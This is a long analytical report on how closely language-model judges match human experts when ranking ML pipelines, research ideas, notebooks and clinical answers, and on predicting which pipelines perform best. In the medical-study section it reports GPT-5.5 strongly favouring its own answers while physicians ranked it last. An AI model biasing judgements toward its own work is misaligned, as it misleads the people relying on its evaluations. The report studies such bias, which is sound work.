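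*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026), a paper on describing what a language model's neurons do, used the test. Three graduate students compared pairs of descriptions on 50 items without knowing which method had written them. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 0.897 and the students 0.885. With an allowance of 0.15, Gemini beat all three students. The averages suggest that it would have beaten none without an allowance, since a lead of 0.012 is far too small to be significant on 50 items. The result supports using Gemini as a substitute for a student but does not show that it is better.

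The t-test needs at least 30 tasks. Below that, Calderon and colleagues recommend a test that does not assume normally distributed data. In most of their datasets, the best judge began to pass with fewer than 100 items when the allowance was 0.2, and needed about twice as many items when it was 0.1.

More items do not always help. With three experts and 120 comparisons from MT-bench, none of the six language models tested with a plain prompt beat a single expert, although GPT-4o was at least as good as a random expert 77% of the time. Failing the test does not prove that a judge is worse than an expert. When experts disagree a lot, it is hard to tell whether the judge or the left-out expert is closer to the rest, so judges rarely pass.

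### When experts see different tasks

Few experts will read five pipelines for each of 100 tasks, so an organiser may have to divide the tasks among a larger group. The test by Omar and colleagues allows this, as long as every task has choices from at least three people. For a panel of three, its default tolerance of 10% more disagreement allows agreement to fall by

ε = 0.1 × (1 − α),

where α is the human panel's own Krippendorff's alpha. If α is 0.4, replacing one human choice per task with the judge's may lower it by up to 0.06.

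In Omar and colleagues' simulations, where the correct answers were known, judges more accurate than the humans passed the test 88% of the time with 100 items, 94% with 150 and 98% with 200. Judges less accurate than the humans passed less than 5% of the time. The results hardly changed when each annotator labelled only one item instead of all of them.

They also found support in an image dataset with known labels. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average human passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. On all 20 datasets, most of the models that passed with 300 items needed between 70 and 150 to pass.

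Comparing agreement rates can still mislead when few tasks were labelled by two people. In *Auto-Features* (2026), a dataset of car features in adverts, a language model labelled all 1,301 tasks from a human labelling campaign, but only 108 of them had been labelled by two people. Exact agreement was 67.2% between the model and a human and 52.5% between two humans. If the 108 tasks were harder than the rest, that would explain some of the gap. Calculating both figures on those 108 tasks would remove this problem. The human figure also has a margin of error of about 9 points, which the other 1,193 tasks cannot reduce. *Auto-Features* claims only that the model is as reliable as an additional human annotator, a more cautious claim than the raw figures suggest.

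If no two experts label the same items, agreement between them can't be measured. *Vintage Code, Modern Judges* (2025) proposes a method for very small datasets that combines how consistently a judge ranks items with how close its scores are to the human ones. Without overlap, such a method can measure how closely the judge matches the human labels, but not whether another person would have matched them more closely.

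### Choosing which tasks the experts read

An organiser with 200 tasks and time for only 40 would normally pick the 40 at random. In *Metric Match*, Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026) use other language models to choose better. They measure how well the judge agrees with these models on all the tasks. They then draw 20 random subsets, measure the same agreement on each, and give humans the subset whose agreement is closest to that of the full set. If the judge agrees with the other models on 60% of all tasks, a subset on which it agrees with them 75% of the time is probably too easy.

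On 15 datasets, the method reduced the average error by 18.7% compared with random selection, and it needed 32.5% fewer human labels for the same accuracy. For the pipeline organiser, that would mean about 27 tasks instead of 40. The method beat random selection 84% of the time when estimating a judge's reliability, but 65% of the time when determining whether that reliability exceeded a required level.

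Unell and colleagues tested the method on correlations and similar measures for numerical scores, so its gains may not carry over to top-choice agreement. The estimate is also no longer guaranteed to be right on average, and the usual confidence intervals assume a random sample, which the chosen subset is not. If the judge and the other models favour the same pipelines for reasons that experts do not share, the subset may reflect how often the judge agrees with those models but not how often it agrees with experts.

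One method that Unell and colleagues compared with their own keeps the random sample and corrects the estimate afterwards. Suppose the judge agrees with a second model on 60% of all 200 tasks but on 65% of the 40 random ones, and with the experts on 70% of those 40. The random tasks seem slightly easier than the full set, so the corrected estimate of agreement with the experts is 60 + (70 − 65) = 65%. This method did worse than their own in their tests, but it suits an organiser who needs a defensible interval.

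### More tasks or more experts

The table shows four ways to spend 60 expert choices, assuming 70% agreement, a ρ of 0.5 and different experts for each task.

| Design | Worth this many independent comparisons | Margin of error | Pairs of experts on the same task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 tasks, one expert each | 60 | 12 points | 0 |
| 30 tasks, two experts each | 40 | 14 points | 30 |
| 20 tasks, three experts each | 30 | 16 points | 60 |
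| 12 tasks, five experts each | 20 | 20 points | 120 |

Adding tasks is usually more useful than adding experts per task if the goal is to estimate how often the judge matches an expert, or if the judge will work on several kinds of data. But measuring how often experts agree with each other requires at least two experts per task. Three allow a majority choice and the tests described above.

More experts are worthwhile if the judge's agreement varies widely between panel members, or if experts often disagree on the same task. In the study of research reports, the vote pattern implies a design effect of only about 1.3 with five experts per pair, so several votes on the same pair give only slightly less precision than the same number of independent votes would. An organiser can get some of both benefits by recruiting ten experts and assigning a different group of three to each task.

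A pilot of about ten tasks can help with the decision. If the pilot experts rarely agree, the organiser should first check whether they understood the question the same way. If they did not, a larger study would measure their disagreement more precisely without correcting the misunderstanding.

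## How closely judges have matched people on data science and machine learning research

A search of research preprints up to late 2026 found no study in which a language model ranked several machine learning pipelines for the same task and blinded experts then picked their favourite. The search did not cover company reports or medical databases, so one may exist elsewhere. The closest evidence comes from people who chose between two finished data analyses, compared research proposals, or marked projects and notebooks.

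### Users choosing between two analyses

*DSArena* comes closest to the design because its users compare complete pieces of data science work. They upload their own data to the website and describe what they want to know. The user picks one language model, and the site adds a second. Both models use the same software to prepare the data, write and run code, and produce a report. The user sees the two results in random order, without the models' names, and votes for one. Over four months, 779 users cast 2,038 votes on 12 models.

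Three LLM judges voted on 500 of these pairs under the same blinded conditions. Claude Sonnet 5.5 agreed with the user on 67.2% of them, MiMo V2.6 Pro on 66.6% and GPT-5.6 Luna on 66.2%, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Each figure has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the differences between the judges are not meaningful. Each pair received only one human vote, so we don't know whether a second person would have matched the users more often.

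The voters are users of the site, not a vetted panel of experts. They know their own question better than an outside expert would, but some may not notice a statistical mistake. They also differed from the judges in what they tended to choose.

| Analysis with | Users chose it | Judges chose it, on average |
|---|---|---|
| More figures | 69.7% | 56.7% |
| More pages | 68.9% | 57.6% |
| More tool calls | 60.6% | 67.9% |
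| More generated files | 64.9% | 71.7% |
| Shorter running time | 37.4% | 31.1% |

Each row leaves out pairs in which the two analyses were equal on that feature. When the reports had different numbers of figures, always picking the one with more would have matched users' choices 69.7% of the time, slightly more often than any of the language models did on all 500 pairs.

That rule would work less well on the whole site. Across all 2,038 votes, users chose the report with more figures only 57.2% of the time and the one with more pages 50.4% of the time, so the 500 sampled pairs seem unusual in this respect. Users probably do prefer more figures, though. In a model of all the votes that controlled for the competing language models and eight other features, having more figures still clearly raised a report's chance of winning, while having more pages did not.

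Users and judges also gave different reasons for their choices. Users cited a more complete analysis in 61% of the votes with a recorded reason, a more accurate one in 49% and better charts in 32%. The judges' explanations focused on validation, consistent numbers and statistical support for the conclusions. In one comparison of survival analyses, the user chose the report with the stronger charts, but all three judges chose the other one. Two of them praised it for handling incomplete follow-up properly and for not treating a non-significant result as proof of no difference.

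In 37 pairs, the judges agreed that one report had better figures and the other was more correct. Users chose the more correct report in 15 of these pairs (40.5%), while the judges chose it in 67.6% to 78.4%. The judges themselves had decided which report was more correct, so they could be expected to favor it, and the gap does not show that they were more rigorous than the users. An independent statistician would have to check the 37 pairs to determine who was right. The sample is also small, with a 95% interval for the users' figure of about 25% to 58%.

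The disagreements also changed the ranking of the 12 models. *DSArena* built one leaderboard from the users' votes on the 500 pairs and one from each judge's votes. The rank correlation with the users' leaderboard was 0.643 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, 0.538 for MiMo V2.6 Pro and 0.455 for GPT-5.6 Luna, which was also one of the 12 competitors. With only 12 models, even the highest correlation has an uncertainty interval of roughly 0.1 to 0.9. A second group of users would not have reproduced the first group's leaderboard perfectly either.

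The main lesson for a pipeline study is that if experts see a finished report with charts, their choices will partly reflect their taste in charts. Showing them code and a validation plan instead reduces this effect.

### Researchers comparing proposals

A research proposal is like a pipeline that nobody has run, since the reader has to predict whether it will work. *Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 6,000 blinded comparisons of such proposals from 105 computer science researchers, from PhD students to faculty and industry researchers. Each AI system received the titles and abstracts of the papers cited by one published paper, and used them to propose a new method. The 24 systems were 14 language models and five research agents, with each agent run on two models.

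A researcher who had reported expertise in the topic then compared two proposals, shown in random order, on novelty, feasibility, significance, specificity and overall quality. For overall quality, the researcher was asked which idea they would rather invest time and resources in, which is close to the decision a company makes when it chooses a pipeline to develop.

Fourteen LLM judges tried to predict these verdicts and got half a point for each pair the researcher had called a tie. On overall quality, Gemini 3 Pro Preview did best at 72.6% and GPT-4o worst at 59.5%, compared with 50.6% for guessing. Most judges scored in the low or middle 60s. Feasibility was harder to predict. Scores ranged from 54.9% to 64.6%, and only three judges got above 60%.

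Small differences between judges in this range mean little. Chen and colleagues later tested 11 of the judges on 500 pairs, showing each pair in both orders. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which had ranked second of 14 on the full set, ranked seventh of 11 on the smaller one. Position bias also varied widely. GPT-4o gave the same verdict in both orders on only 45.0% of pairs, compared with 70.6% to 92.5% for the other ten judges.

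On 3,888 pairs with at least two reviewers, Chen and colleagues report 56.8% agreement on overall quality and a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.61. These figures are inconsistent, so it is unclear how often the researchers agreed with each other. Across the whole benchmark, about 44% of verdicts favoured the first proposal, 45% favoured the second and 11% were ties. With that mix, 56.8% agreement would give an alpha of about 0.27 by the usual formula for unordered categories, and an alpha of 0.61 would need about 77% agreement.

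The two calculations may give different results because they treat ties differently, and the difference greatly affects how the judges compare with researchers. The best judge matches a researcher far more often than a colleague would if researchers agree with each other 57% of the time, but somewhat less often if they agree 77% of the time. Chen and colleagues conclude only that current judges cannot reliably reproduce expert preferences.

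The lower figure is plausible because average agreement in small trials of the same method was 54% for four biologists and 56% for four physicists, close to the 58% between two people in *The Alien Space of Science*.

### Scores for research ideas

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) used scores instead of choices in *InsightPro*. Their system generates ideas for AI research from a database of earlier findings, and they wanted to know whether LLM judges could evaluate those ideas. Six systems, all running on GPT-6 Astra, each produced one idea for each of 12 research areas. Three experts scored the 72 ideas on six qualities without knowing which system had produced each one.

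Averaged over the six qualities, the correlation between two experts' scores was 0.57. GPT-6 Astra, now acting as the judge, had a correlation of 0.59 with the experts. Weaker judges had lower correlations, the lowest being 0.43 for Qwen3.8-27B. Liu and colleagues conclude that GPT-6 Astra agrees with the experts about as well as they agree with each other.

The gap of 0.02 is far too small to show that the judge is ahead, since a correlation of 0.57 on 72 ideas has an interval of about 0.39 to 0.71. If the 0.59 is a correlation with the average of the three experts' scores, it also has the same advantage as agreement with a majority vote. When experts correlate with each other at 0.57, it would correspond to a correlation of only about 0.50 with a single expert, which would put the judge slightly behind.

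GPT-6 Astra judged ideas that it had written, which could bias its scores. A general preference for its own work would do little harm, because it would raise all 72 scores together and leave the correlation unchanged. A preference for whichever ideas look most like its own would be a bigger problem.

The correlation also does not measure how often the judge and an expert would have picked the same idea within a research area. Some of the correlation may come from differences between areas, as happened with Landesberg's chatbot prompts. The data cover six ideas in each of 12 areas, so they could be used for a small test of top-choice agreement.

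Soundness was the hardest quality to agree on, for the experts and for every judge. Liu and colleagues found a possible reason when they had the judges score short summaries of ideas and then longer write-ups of the same ideas. For ideas from their single-agent system, GPT-6 Astra's average soundness score rose from 3.58 to 4.12 out of 5, although the core ideas had not changed. Its scores for the importance of the problem fell slightly. A judge may therefore rate a pipeline as sounder simply because its author explained more of it, which is another reason to describe all candidates at the same level of detail.

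### Plans for experiments

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller (2026) studied judgements of experiment plans in chemistry. Ten language models each had to identify which of 20 possible mechanisms governed a simulated reaction. Each model could propose up to five experiments and was told after each one how well every mechanism fitted the data so far.

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored the models' reasoning from 0 to 2 on whether the proposed experiment would separate the remaining explanations and, separately, on how precisely the model predicted what each explanation implied. When one of the judges had written the reasoning, only the other judge's score counted. Two researchers with chemistry expertise scored 60 of the same passages, six from each model, without seeing the models' names or the judges' scores.

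The table gives the rank correlations, first for each model's average score and then for single passages.

| What they scored | Expert with expert | Judges with first expert | Judges with second expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment design, by model | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Experiment design, by passage | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| Predictions, by model | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Predictions, by passage | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.72 |

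The first row is weak evidence that the judges did as well as a second expert, or better, on experiment design. The correlation between the two experts was 0.60, but with only ten models, its 95% interval runs from −0.26 to 0.91. The experts may not have ranked the models similarly at all, so matching their correlation doesn't show that the judges did well.

The second row is more relevant to choosing a pipeline, because that means deciding on individual proposals. In that row, the experts agreed with each other more than either agreed with the judges, though the intervals overlap, so the gap may be partly due to chance. Kuroki and colleagues consider the evidence for the design scores positive but less consistent than the evidence for the predictions, which met all the criteria they had set.

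After they set aside reasoning written by the two judges, their sample also had no passage that both judges gave a design score of 0. The study therefore cannot show whether experts would agree with the judges about a really bad plan. A pipeline study with few leaking candidates would have a similar limitation.

### Marks for projects and notebooks

Agreement on marks is different again, because a judge can give every project roughly the right mark and still rank them in the wrong order. For *Benchmarking AI Performance on End-to-End Data Science Projects*, Hughes and Alexander (2026) collected 40 projects that university students had written using public data from the city of Toronto. Each included a short paper and code to download, clean and test the data. Two people marked each project independently on 17 criteria worth 45 points, then settled their differences by discussion.

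The automated grader, based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave total marks within 10% of the human marks. Hughes and Alexander had adjusted its prompts using some of the 40 projects in their final check, so the agreement is likely to be somewhat closer than it would be on new projects.

Even a 10% error can easily make the wrong project win. If two projects both deserve 36 points, the grader could give one 33 and the other 39. A project that deserves 34 could score higher than one that deserves 38.

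As a check, GPT-5.2 marked the same 40 projects. Its marks had a correlation of 0.85 with those of Claude Sonnet 4.5, but this measures agreement between two language models, not agreement with people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave an average of 25.4 points and GPT-5.2 gave 20.3. No average human mark could be within 10% of both, so at least one of the models must have missed that standard.

Databricks, a data software company, has tested LLM judges on machine learning notebooks, the closest of these materials to the pipelines in this report. *Using MemAlign to Improve Evaluation of Traditional Machine Learning in Genie Code*, by Nosov, Martinović and colleagues, is the company's account of its own product, Genie Code, which writes complete notebooks from a user's request. Nine judges each scored one aspect of a notebook from 1 to 3, and human experts scored 50 notebooks using the same instructions.

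On four aspects, the average difference between judge and expert was at most 0.10 points. The judges did much worse on others.

| Aspect | Average error at first | After learning from expert feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Model training | 0.680 | 0.180 |
| Use of the trained model | 0.562 | 0.125 |
| Filling in missing values | 0.474 | 0.053 |

A judge would get an error of 0.68 if it were one point off on about two thirds of the notebooks. Nosov and colleagues report that the judges gave scores that were too high and often missed subtle faults, such as a flawed way of filling in missing values or a training loop that ran but made no logical sense.

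The improvement came from MemAlign, a tool that turns experts' written comments into general guidelines and retrieves examples of similar notebooks when the judge scores a new one. Nosov and colleagues tested each judge on notebooks it had not learned from. The error for data exploration rose slightly from 0.407, but the change was not statistically significant. The human graders disagreed most on that aspect, so the judge had no consistent standard to learn from their comments.

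These results are weak evidence about ranking, since a judge that lowers every notebook's score by the same amount keeps them in the same order. The judges also learned from the same group of experts they were tested against. Some of the gain may therefore come from learning that group's standards, and the improvement could be smaller when measured against a different panel.

### What a shared first place can hide

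*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, the medical study mentioned earlier, compared judges with specialists on which system they rated best and how they ranked all the systems. In the study, 149 US physicians compared answers to real clinical questions from their own specialties. The answers came from GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenEvidence, a specialised medical tool. The physicians rated each pair on five criteria, including accuracy and completeness, without knowing which system had written which answer. The three general models then judged the same pairs.

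The judges mostly agreed with the physicians that OpenEvidence was best. The choice was not hard, since OpenEvidence's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 25 to 39 percentage points on every criterion. On accuracy, each of the other three lost more often than it won.

The judges and physicians agreed little on the order below first place. GPT-5.5's rankings had an average Kendall's tau of −0.200 with the physicians', compared with 0.467 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.267 for Claude Opus 4.8. A judge that matched the physicians' first choice and ordered the other three systems at random would average 0.5, which is higher than any of the three judges scored. Combining the three into a jury did not help, as it averaged −0.067.

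The averages also show that GPT-5.5 and the jury each disagreed with the physicians about the best system on at least one criterion. A judge that ranks the physicians' favourite first cannot have a tau below 0, however it ranks the other three. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers on accuracy and clinical usefulness, while the physicians ranked it last on all five criteria.

Some of the disagreement lower in the ranking is harmless. The physicians rated Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 almost equally on accuracy, so a judge that swapped them made no serious mistake. Overrating GPT-5.5 would matter more, because a hospital that could not use OpenEvidence and asked GPT-5.5 for the next best choice could end up with the system its physicians liked least.

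Agreement on the best system overall is also weaker than agreement on individual questions. The judges could have picked OpenEvidence most often while choosing it on different questions from the physicians. Similarly, a judge and a panel might both conclude that agent E writes the best pipelines but disagree about when to use another agent.

The physicians' agreement with each other looks high at 74% to 77%, but this counts two ratings as agreeing if they are within one step on a five-step scale, so "about equal" agrees with "somewhat better" whichever answer was favoured. Weighted kappa, which penalises larger disagreements more, was between 0.23 and 0.38 on four of the criteria and only 0.09 for how easy an answer was to verify.

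OpenEvidence also ran the survey and supplied most of the questions from its own users. It emailed 12,000 physicians, of whom 149 completed the evaluation, and about half of those had accounts with the company. The researchers who analysed the data had no affiliation with OpenEvidence. These facts matter more for deciding whether OpenEvidence is the best tool than for comparing the physicians with the judges, who rated the same answers.

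### Why the figures differ

Much of the variation comes from what people had to judge. LLM judges come closest to people on qualities that a reader can check on the page and do worst on whether a method would work. In *Ideation Arena*, every judge scored lower on feasibility than on specificity. At Databricks, the judges were accurate from the start on whether a notebook logged its experiments and used sensible metrics, but not on whether it trained its model properly. Choosing between the five churn candidates depends mostly on judging whether a method would work. The experts' low agreement on soundness in *InsightPro* suggests that people find this harder too, so a lower figure for pipelines would not necessarily be the judge's fault.

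The kind of rater probably matters as well, but these studies cannot show how much. Users in *DSArena* favoured reports with more figures, and trained statisticians might have agreed with the judges more often, but no study had both groups vote on the same pairs. The judges agreed with *DSArena* users about as closely as they typically agreed with researchers in *Ideation Arena*, but the material differed so much that the similarity may be a coincidence.

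The figures also depend on how close the candidates were. OpenEvidence was far ahead of its rivals, so first place was easy to agree on. In *DSArena*, the strongest model won 88.5% of its comparisons and the weakest 14.5%, so many of the pairs must have been unevenly matched, yet the judges still disagreed with users on a third of the pairs. Liu and colleagues compared their own two systems with the four strongest alternatives, all running on the same model, which probably made the ideas harder to separate. The candidates on a good agent's shortlist are likely to be similarly hard to separate.

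Most of these figures come from choices between two options, and agreement falls as the number of options grows. To estimate the drop, suppose the candidates are equally strong on average, and the judge's and expert's opinions of them follow bell curves with a fixed correlation. A judge that agrees with an expert on 67% of pairs would then make the same first choice among five candidates a little over 40% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Two experts who agree on 57% of pairs would pick the same one of five only about 28% of the time. A judge that reaches 40% agreement on five pipelines would therefore be about as good as the ones in *DSArena*.

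## Whether experts and language models pick the pipelines that perform best

All of these comparisons use people's choices as the standard. Other studies use results from running the candidate pipelines to check whether experts or language models picked the best one. This is a more direct test for a company that cares only about predictive performance. It also shows how well agreement with experts indicates a good choice, since the experts may be wrong.

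### How well experts predict results

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked 25 researchers to predict results in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text. Each question described two ideas for the same goal, such as two ways of getting around a chatbot's safety training. The researchers predicted which idea would perform better on most of a set of benchmarks, and the correct answers came from published papers. Five researchers with a background in the topic judged each of the 45 pairs, taking about nine minutes per judgement.

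Their majority vote was right on 22 of the 45 pairs, or 48.9%, about the rate expected from guessing. The 95% interval runs from 34% to 64%, so they may have had some skill that 45 pairs were too few to detect.

Wen and colleagues also give a "ceiling" of 60.0%, based on the best expert in each of the five topics, but they chose those experts by their scores on the same pairs. If five people flipped coins for nine pairs, the best would get about 69% right on average, so the 60.0% is no evidence of skill. Individual experts sided with the majority 75.1% of the time, which is similarly unimpressive because each majority included the individual's own vote, and five coin-flippers would side with theirs 69% of the time.

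The 45 pairs may have been unusually hard. Wen and colleagues call them a challenging subset, and their prediction system scored 64.4% on them but 77% on the full test set of 1,585 pairs.

Experts' opinions of an idea can also change once someone has tried it. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, had 43 researchers each carry out one NLP idea. People had written 19 of the ideas and a language model the other 24. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on each project and wrote a short paper about the results. Blinded experts had scored the ideas beforehand, and blinded experts scored the finished projects, both on a scale from 1 to 10.

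| Score | Before the work | After the work |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness, model's ideas | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Effectiveness, people's ideas | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall, model's ideas | 5.38 | 3.41 |
| Overall, people's ideas | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The model's ideas scored clearly higher than people's at first. After the projects were carried out, people's ideas scored higher on average, but with only 43 projects that difference was not statistically significant.

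The early scores were also poor predictors of how well individual ideas worked. The correlation between expected and actual effectiveness was 0.17 for the model's ideas and 0.02 for people's. Both figures are imprecise, and inconsistent scoring by reviewers would push them towards zero. Si and colleagues found that reviewers of the untested ideas often assumed the method would work and rarely commented on experimental details. Reviewers of the finished projects saw weak results, missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements. An expert reading candidate E's description could make the same mistake by assuming that its 60 ratios improve the predictions.

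Predicting winners can be just as hard outside machine learning. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), 15 practitioners predicted the winners of 50 A/B tests, in which a website shows two versions of a page to different visitors. They were right 48.5% of the time, and the majority's choice was right in 24 of the 50 tests.

Experts do better when they can test their ideas. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) had 24 experts and 20 language models plan experiments for eight machine learning tasks, while a separate AI agent wrote and ran the code. They compared the models with the best expert attempt on each task. Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest model, needed a little less than half the computing time to reach the same score. The 95% interval is wide, from 23% to 87% of the experts' time.

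The strongest experts handled noise better than the models did. These experts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than this variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, the number that sets the random choices in training.

None of these experts had to choose among finished pipelines for the same task. Zheng and colleagues tested language models on this choice but describe only one case with human judges. The judges favoured a large neural network, although a simpler model based on decision trees performed better. It is therefore still largely unknown how accurately experts pick the best-performing pipeline, and the results for research ideas suggest that their accuracy could be low.

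### Choosing a pipeline by reading it

Zheng and colleagues tested language models on pairs drawn from 895 pipelines that AI agents had written for 26 MLE-bench tasks. Each pipeline appears in about 41 of the 18,438 pairs, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent pairs would. DeepSeek-V3.2 picked the better-performing pipeline 61.5% of the time, compared with 58.8% for GPT-5.1 and 50.8% for a rule that always chose the more complex pipeline.

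Both models received the code and a written report on the data. For each report, GPT-5.1 wrote a script that summarised the dataset, a person checked that the script had run properly, and GPT-5.1 put the output into plain language. One report included a warning that accuracy was a poor measure because only 8.5% of cases were positive. On a smaller set of 2,292 pairs, DeepSeek was right 56.7% of the time with the code alone, 59.0% with the raw statistics and 61.3% with the written report. An organiser should therefore give the judge and the experts the same description of the data.

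Picking the best of five pipelines was much harder. DeepSeek succeeded 31.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The earlier bell-curve estimate for pairs and groups of five gives about 33%.

Even a modest advantage over guessing can help an agent that generates many candidates. Zheng and colleagues built an agent that writes ten possible improvements at a time, has a language model compare them, and runs only the winner. On five scientific tasks, it reached the standard agent's best result in a sixth of the time and finished 6% higher on a measure of how many human competitors it beat. The test was small, with three runs per task, and three of the five tasks had also supplied pairs for the prediction study.

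Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, tested a similar choice on 1,000 pairs of pipelines, each pair derived from the same earlier version. The correct answer was the pipeline that led to the best test score after any further changes. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were right 65% to 67% of the time. A language model that read the reasoning of all three before deciding was right 69% of the time.

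Short trial runs improved accuracy far more than extra opinions did. Accuracy rose to 78.5% when an agent could spend five minutes running simplified versions of the two candidates, and to 84.0% with four hours. The most useful trials kept the full dataset and simplified training in other ways. For a small table like the churn data, five minutes may be enough to run every candidate in full.

Foster and colleagues then added both methods to a research agent that had to choose one of 15 candidates at each step. They scored the agent on a scale where 1 is the best published result for a task. Random choice gave 0.684, reading gave 0.711 and trial runs gave 0.729. Running all 15 candidates and choosing the best validation score would have given 0.748, ignoring the extra computing time. Reading therefore achieved about 42% of the possible gain over random choice, and trial runs about 70%.

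### Predicting how much a change will help

Picking the wrong pipeline matters little if it performs nearly as well as the right one. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, measured this more directly by asking five language models to predict scores. For each of eight Kaggle tasks from MLE-bench, three models each proposed and carried out 12 changes to a working pipeline, for a total of 288. The researchers excluded failed runs and unusable predictions, which left 269 changes.

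The researchers wanted a wide range of outcomes, so they wrote prompts requesting that half of the changes raise the score and half lower it. They gave each predicting model the current code and its score, the proposed change and the exact edit to the code. They divided each gain or loss by the standard deviation for its task so that they could combine tasks with different metrics.

| Model | R² | Right about the direction |
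|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% |

R² is the square of the correlation *r* between predicted and actual gains, and it measures the share of the variation in the predictions that a straight-line relationship with the actual gains explains. All five models underestimated large changes. For an actual gain of two standard deviations, Claude Opus 5.5 predicted about 1.2 on average. Underestimating every gain in the same proportion would not change a ranking.

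Bansal and colleagues use R² to estimate the value of following a model's first choice. Suppose predicted and actual gains both follow bell curves and the judge chooses the highest prediction among *K* candidates. Let *e* be the average distance of the highest of *K* values above the mean, in standard deviations. For five candidates, *e* is 1.16. The candidate with the highest prediction is then *e* above the mean in predicted gain, but its actual gain is only *r* times as far above the mean on average. A perfect judge would pick the candidate with the highest actual gain, which is *e* above the mean. The judge's share of the best candidate's gain is therefore

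*r* × *e* / *e* = *r* = √R²,

where both gains start from the average candidate. The number of candidates cancels out. With an R² of 0.49, Claude Opus 5.5 would get about 70% of the best candidate's gain. Kimi K3 would get 36%. This share is the same quantity as Landesberg's recovery.

The 70% is probably too high for a real shortlist. Half of the changes came from prompts that asked for a worse score, so the changes differed more in quality than a good agent's best candidates would. If real gains varied half as much and the prediction errors stayed the same size, R² would fall from 0.49 to about 0.19 and the share from 70% to 44%. The real outcomes also did not closely follow a bell curve, because most changes had little effect.

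Results varied greatly between tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 had an R² of 0.94 for detecting toxic comments but 0.39 for identifying dog breeds. GPT-6 Astra's R² ranged from 0.81 on a table of artificial data to 0.02 on classifying leaves. Each task had at most 36 changes, so some of this variation is chance, but an organiser should not assume that a judge's accuracy on one kind of data will hold for another. One proposal for the dog breed task was meant to lower a model's score by making its settings more restrictive. Claude Opus 5.5 predicted that the score would fall by 1.29 standard deviations, but it rose by 1.00.

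The models did not favour their own ideas. A model's predictions for its own ideas were only 0.01 standard deviations more optimistic than other models' predictions for the same changes (95% interval −0.06 to 0.08). In Ansari and colleagues' study of medical answers, by contrast, all eight models ranked their own answers too high. Predicting a score may leave less room for taste than ranking answers does, but the studies also used different models and material.

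### Learning from earlier results

Language models predict better when they have learned from the results of similar experiments. Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs of ideas and let it search for related papers. Its accuracy on the 1,585 test pairs rose from 52% to 77%. On the 45 pairs that the experts judged, it was right on 29, seven more than the experts' majority vote. The 95% interval for its accuracy on those 45 pairs is about 49% to 78%, so the evidence that it beats experts is weaker than the 16-point gap suggests. It was also right on 21 of 33 pairs that compared ideas from the study by Si and colleagues with existing methods. Those results were unpublished, so the system could not have memorised them.

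Much smaller models can learn the same skill. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, trained a model with eight billion parameters on pairs of methods from public NLP leaderboards. It scored 77.1%, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. Each pair was shown in both orders, and an answer counted only if the model chose the correct idea both times, so guessing independently each time would have scored 25%.

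The small model's advantage depended on test pairs being similar to its training data, which covered other methods from the same leaderboards. On 705 pairs from outside NLP, it scored 45.7%, about the same as GPT-5's 46.0%. A version trained to explain its reasoning reached 67.5% on test pairs from Wen and colleagues. Mule and colleagues compare this with GPT-4.1's score of 51.4% before training, but the trained GPT-4.1 system had scored 77%.

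In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an even smaller model on about 497,000 runs of machine learning programs. It predicted the validation score to within 5% for 78.1% of new programs, compared with 18.6% for the better of two large models without this training. But all 17 test tasks also appeared in its training data, and repeating a typical result for each task was within 5% for 55.2% of programs. Much of the small model's lead therefore came from having learned the usual range of scores. A 5% margin is also too wide to rank close candidates, since F1 scores of 0.62 and 0.64 are less than 5% apart.

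Putting earlier results in the prompt can give an organiser some of the same benefit without training a model. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,653 experiments on training and running language models. In five settings, Claude Opus 5 ranked new experiments with an average correlation of 0.51 without earlier results and 0.77 with results from the same setting. When it chose three of 16 candidates, having those results reduced the share of the best candidate's gain that it missed by 58% on average.

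Wang and colleagues tested 13 models in one of these settings. Even the weakest model, when given earlier results, ranked the experiments better than the strongest model without them. Giving a model more time to reason raised its correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65. A telephone company that has kept the results of its old churn pipelines should therefore include those results in the prompt and show them to the experts too.

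### Progress from 2025 to late 2026

Reported accuracy has risen since 2025, even for models with no special training.

| Study | What the model had to predict | Best single model without special training |
|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, 2025 | The better of two research ideas, with the same answer in both orders | About 52% |
| Zheng and colleagues, January 2026 | The better of two pipelines | 61.5% |
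| Foster and colleagues, August 2026 | The better of two versions of a pipeline, without near-ties | 67.4% |
| Bansal and colleagues, October 2026 | Whether a change raises or lowers the score | 82% |

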